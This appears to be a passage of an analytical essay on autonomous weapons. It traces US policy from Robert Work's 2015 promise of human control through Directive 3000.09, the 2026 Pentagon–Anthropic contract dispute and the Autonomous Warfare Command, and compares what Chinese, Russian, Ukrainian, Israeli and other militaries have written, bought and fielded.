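Even officers responsible for such weapons have misunderstood the policy. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office who said in 2021 that policy required a person to be involved in the decision to authorize an engagement. This mistake makes Work's contrast between the US and authoritarian regimes look firmer than it was. His promise that only people would decide on lethal force described what he and other officials intended, and their successors could decide otherwise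 without violating the directive.

### Work's later positions

Work himself became more favorable to autonomous weapons after leaving office. He was vice chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. In 2015 Work had presented human control as the ethical choice, but at a public meeting of the commission in January 2021 he said that autonomous weapons might make fewer mistakes than people and so reduce casualties, and called it a "moral imperative" to at least pursue that possibility. The Eisenhower School seminar had anticipated this argument five years earlier, when it wrote that people might one day see a failure to use the full capabilities of autonomy as unethical.

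In its final report, published in March 2021, the commission opposed a global treaty banning autonomous weapons. It said militaries could lawfully use properly designed and tested autonomous weapons if a human commander or operator authorized their use. It also doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and expected Russia and China not to comply with one. But it wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only people could authorize a nuclear launch, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

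Opponents of a treaty argue that the United States should keep building autonomous weapons because Russia and China would break a ban. In 2015 Work also cited authoritarian governments as a reason to keep building, but he argued that they would automate because they distrust their soldiers. A government might cheat on a treaty even if it trusted its soldiers completely, or comply despite distrusting them because it feared American weapons more than it wanted its own. Expecting Russia and China to break a ban therefore does not support Work's account of why they would automate.

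In April 2021 Work proposed his own rules in a CNAS paper, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*. Such weapons would operate within a responsible human chain of command and the law of war. As in his example of the pilots off Saipan, a person would answer for the attack, and the weapon could choose among the targets that person had allowed.

### US policy in 2026

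On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the first time the policy has had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version by early December, which would leave the 2023 text in place.

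The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a bill that would write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could no longer drop it by changing its own policy.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, were disputing who could set limits on military AI. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

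Anthropic argued that current AI models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety* reports. The Pentagon argued that it could not let a private company dictate how the military used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, so a contract allowing any lawful use would leave decisions about them mainly to the Pentagon's own reviewers.

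On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department then ordered its removal from military systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued. In August a federal judge blocked one designation, but the company was still fighting another under a different law (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). It lost that case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the Pentagon could exclude Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a security risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling was about procurement and did not settle whether the military should use fully autonomous weapons.

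In 2015 Work, then the Pentagon's second-ranking official, presented human control of lethal force as the American way of war. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic, a supplier that insisted on a version of that principle in writing. The Pentagon may have wanted only to keep the option open, so its position doesn't establish that it planned to have Claude select and attack targets. Anthropic's objection was narrower than Work's original promise because it rested on the models being unreliable, and so would weaken as they improved.

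Five days after the appeals ruling, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters to unite the military's scattered drone programs. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the command's start date (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where an outnumbered English army beat the French with longbows. The longbows were an offset in Work's sense, but the memo's mission statement stresses large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons and "winning the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy's losses should cost more than one's own.

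## What authoritarian and democratic militaries have done since

Nobody outside a government can reliably count its fully autonomous weapons. According to Kania's *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), the autonomy of Chinese drones is as hard to judge from their appearance as the Reaper's. In *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (2025), Nouwens still found it impossible to measure accurately how far the PLA had built AI into its forces.

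Sales claims are also inconclusive. In November 2019 US Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned that Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy". But *Compliance by Design III* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war center at West Point, concludes that China's exported armed drones work mainly as remotely piloted aircraft, with some autonomy in navigation and basic targeting. The best evidence is what soldiers have used in combat, because sellers have reason to exaggerate a drone's autonomy and diplomats have reason to play it down. China hasn't fought a war in more than four decades, so the evidence about its military is mostly writings, purchases and demonstrations.

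### What Chinese military writers say

Most published PLA writing is firm that people must stay in charge. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) ran keyword searches on more than 145,000 articles from PLA Daily, the newspaper of the commission that runs the Chinese armed forces. Articles saying that a human commander keeps the final decision rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The newspaper's AI coverage also grew greatly, so these articles' share of it rose only from about 5% to 6%. Their usual argument is that only a person can bear responsibility for war.

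A commander can keep the final decision without approving each shot. *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2022) describes a PLA Daily article that called having a human in the loop an intermediate stage and having a human on the loop the coming trend. According to DT Next, a later article in the newspaper presented "humans plan and AI executes" as a better model. Under that model, a commander could approve a list of targets and leave a machine to find and attack them. This is close to what Work meant by human control when he described the pilots off Saipan.

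For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Some warned that unmanned weapons could escape control and kill innocent people, and called for a human in the loop. Others expected AI to surpass most commanders and eventually dominate battlefield decisions. A Chinese text on air warfare, reported on by The Washington Times (2026), also foresees AI systems directing autonomous aircraft in combat. Much of the PLA's caution is about AI's current abilities, so it could fade as AI improves.

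Chinese journal articles show the same caution as the official newspaper. *China’s Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reviewed 130 such articles published from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of these, and people in the defense industry wrote 16. Many of the experts doubted that the technology was trustworthy. They worried that AI couldn't tell combatants from civilians, that nobody could explain its recommendations, and that losing control of it could start or escalate a war. They also worried about data, because exercises are a poor substitute for combat and the PLA still kept some records on paper.

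Bresnick doesn't claim that these authors influence the PLA, and AI has improved greatly since they wrote. But it was machines that they distrusted. Some did want more autonomy, because jamming can cut a drone's radio link and signals travel badly underwater. Others thought China should build better communications instead.

### Distrust of Chinese officers

The best evidence for Work's explanation comes from what the PLA has tried to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) collects more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The paper suggests that the PLA may be particularly interested in decision-support software because it lacks trust in its officers' judgment.

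Distrust did lead to AI here, as Work expected, but the software advises commanders rather than replacing them. The concern about officers is also more their inexperience than their disloyalty. The study largely sets aside autonomous vehicles, so it can't show whether the same distrust affects weapons. An earlier CSET study of 343 AI-related contracts from 2020 did include them. More than a third were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, but the contracts showed no particular focus on lethal autonomous weapons.

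One of the newer requests was for software to monitor mobile phones and score people by the risky websites they had registered on. Probasco and colleagues couldn't tell whether the PLA meant to monitor its own personnel. If it did, it would be responding to distrust by using AI to watch its people instead of replacing them.

China's leadership is clearly concerned about loyalty in the military. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of General Zhang Youxia and General Liu Zhenli, which left Xi Jinping with only one of the six men he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022. Lim argues that the purges and the investment in AI are both responses to Xi's doubts about his army. Lim expects fear to corrupt the reports that decision-support software learns from. Systems that identify targets from sensor data are much less exposed to this problem. Distrust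 may therefore undermine the software meant to make up for weak commanders while doing little harm to autonomous weapons.

### Chinese weapons and the proposed ban

In July 2024 Jacob Stokes of CNAS told The Economist that none of the PLA's lethal weapons appeared to have meaningful autonomy based on AI (*How AI is changing warfare*, 2024). China has since shown more, according to *China's AI Arsenal* (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026). Its September 2025 parade included autonomous jets designed to fly alongside piloted aircraft, an arrangement Work would have called combat teaming.

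In March 2026 a Chinese state-owned company demonstrated Atlas, a system that lets one operator direct up to 96 drones. According to the Lieber Institute, the company claims that the drones can distinguish targets, divide up tasks and strike by themselves. Work had wanted a single American commander to direct a swarm in much the same way. The company's demonstration doesn't show how Atlas would perform under jamming, or how much autonomy the PLA would allow it.

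China says it would ban fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covers hardly any weapon that a military would want. As Kania reports, a weapon has to meet five conditions:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately, whatever the circumstances;
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

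The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) confirms that a weapon must meet all five criteria to fall under the ban. A drone that hunts and kills soldiers by itself would not be banned if its operator could recall it, though it would count as fully autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

Chinese officials still present themselves as defenders of human control. In March 2026 a reporter asked defense ministry spokesman Jiang Bin about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang replied that people must keep control of all AI weapons, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Just over ten years after Work's speech, Jiang was using its contrast between authoritarian and democratic militaries against the United States.

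### Russia

Russia gives other reasons for wanting autonomous systems. Samuel Bendett, an analyst who follows the Russian-language military press, said at an event recorded in CNAS's *Russian Advances in Military Automation and AI* that the defense ministry cites the country's size, harsh climate, long border and demographic problems. Anna Nadibaidze's *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2022) lists autonomy among the priorities for modernizing the armed forces.

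A defense ministry would be unlikely to admit that it distrusted its soldiers. Azure Forum's *Russian military debates AI development and use* describes a debate about the psychological and mental limits of human decision-makers, which is the closest the Russian military comes to Work's "weak link." But people get tired and think slowly in every army, including those of democracies. CNAS (2024) reports that Russian military thinkers expect machines to replace people eventually but say that humans must stay firmly in the loop for now.

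Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that in October 2025 Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a Russian V2U, a strike drone that finds and selects its own targets. In CSIS's *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar* (April 2026), Bondar discusses her finding that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. Much of what outsiders know about these drones comes from Ukrainians, who examine the wreckage but also have an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

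Jamming explains Russia's pursuit of autonomous drones better than distrust of human operators does. Russian and Ukrainian forces constantly jam radio signals, and a drone that can recognize a target can finish its attack after losing contact. But Russia has also spent heavily on keeping operators in contact with their drones. In 2024 it introduced drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam. The cable would have been of little use if Russia had mainly wanted to remove the operator.

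Early versions of the Shahed attack drone flew to coordinates that the crew had entered before launch. The first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio control link was on 19 June 2025, according to Frontliner. This version had more AI than earlier ones, but it also let a person steer it in flight.

Russia has also moved away from the kind of system Work thought the Soviets wanted. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* finds that Russia no longer prioritizes a single, comprehensive automated command system. Battlefield necessity pushed it toward separate programs for specific tactical tasks, mainly directing drones, which now carry out up to 80% of Russian fire missions.

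Losses probably matter as well, because a drone operator can stay farther from the front than an infantryman, and autonomy lets one operator do more. There is less evidence for distrust as a motive. In June 2023 the Wagner mercenary group mutinied and sent an armed column toward Moscow, which gave President Putin good reason to fear armed Russians. He responded by ending Wagner's independence and ordering volunteer fighters to swear allegiance to Russia. No public evidence connects the mutiny to the autonomous drones that appeared later.

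### Ukraine

The most specific report of machines killing people without human oversight concerns a democracy, though one that has postponed elections under martial law. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim, published on 10 June 2026, that Ukraine tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Once soldiers switched the mode on, the drones reportedly killed Russian troops by themselves. Nobody has confirmed the report. This may not be the first such case, since a UN panel wrote in 2021 that Turkish-made drones able to attack without a link to an operator had pursued retreating fighters in Libya. The panel didn't say whether the drones had killed anyone.

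Ukraine's more common systems are less autonomous. Horowitz told Schneider in an interview, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that a person launches the drone, and if jamming cuts the link in the last kilometer or so, software guides it into the target. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise describes partial autonomy, with human oversight still critical when drones attack.

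Ukraine has kept people involved partly because the software makes mistakes. It once classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian, though nobody died, according to an interview in GZERO Media. Ukraine doesn't stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons, according to the same interview. Bendett told International Policy Digest that early AI-enabled autonomy adapts poorly when conditions change fast, which gives both sides a reason to keep human operators for now.

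Ukraine is also short of soldiers. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine’s Frontline* reports that Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, disclosed that 200,000 troops were absent without leave and two million men were evading mobilization. Many frontline units have only 50% to 60% of their authorized strength. Fedorov wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and the final goal is full autonomy.

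These numbers are awkward for Work's contrast, because here an elected government is automating partly because many of its people won't fight.

### Israel, South Korea and the United States

For decades, Israel has had a drone, the Harpy, that fits the American definition of full autonomy. It circles over an area, detects enemy radars and dives into them. People choose the area and the type of target, and the drone picks the radar and attacks it. Israel sold the Harpy to China in the 1990s, so the PLA got one of its first autonomous weapons from a democracy.

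Israel's Lavender software recommends people as targets, but humans carry out the attacks. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check targets independently. If the officers were right, humans approved the targets but exercised very little judgment in doing so.

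South Korea's Super aEgis II is a gun turret that finds and tracks people by itself. Its manufacturer told the BBC in 2015 that the original version could also fire by itself, but that every customer had asked for safeguards, so a person now has to unlock the gun and order it to shoot. The BBC listed air bases in the United Arab Emirates and an armory in Qatar among the places that used it. Neither country is a democracy, so Work's theory implies that these customers would have been especially keen on the version that could fire by itself.

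The US Navy's Phalanx is a rapid-firing gun that protects ships. When too many missiles approach, an operator can switch it to an automatic mode, in which it selects missiles and fires at them. Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have used autonomous weapons since the 1980s, many of them automated defenses like the Phalanx.

### Voting, public opinion and drones

Votes at the United Nations don't divide neatly by type of government. In 2023 the United States supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, while Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. A November 2025 resolution with a stronger call for a treaty won 156 votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee, but the United States joined Russia in voting against it, and China abstained again.

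Voters might restrain democracies' use of autonomous weapons even if diplomats don't. Ash Carter was certain that the American public would insist on human involvement. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 online survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Of six military uses of AI, respondents in every country rated a defense system that destroys enemy units without human intervention as the least appropriate.

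But the average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. People evidently prefer human control, but in most of these countries the average respondent leaned slightly toward accepting a weapon without it. The question described a defensive system, and an offensive one would probably have been less popular.

General support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan than in the other countries, although Taiwan is a democracy. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in overall support. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports a separate experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that found the highest support for autonomous weapons in China. Warnings about hitting the wrong target affected people similarly in all four countries. Chinese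 leaders may therefore face less public resistance, which they also have less need to worry about.

No comparable study counts autonomous weapons by type of government. The nearest is *Droning On* (2017), Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz's study of the spread of drones from 1994 to 2011. It found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and that democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed ones. Most of these drones had human pilots on the ground, so they are a weak proxy for weapons that remove people from the decision to attack.

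### Regime type or war?

Russia and Ukraine come closest to a controlled comparison. Their governments are very different, but they face the same jamming on the same front, and both are short of people. Both have kept human operators where the communications link holds and automated more where it fails. China has a distrustful leadership and far more money than either, but outsiders have seen its most autonomous systems mainly at parades and demonstrations.

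The comparison is limited because Russia and Ukraine study and copy each other's drones, so they aren't independent cases, and because China may have weapons it hasn't shown. Distrust seems to be one reason for the PLA's interest in decision-support software. But for weapons that select human targets, wartime need, jamming and speed explain the record much better than the type of government.
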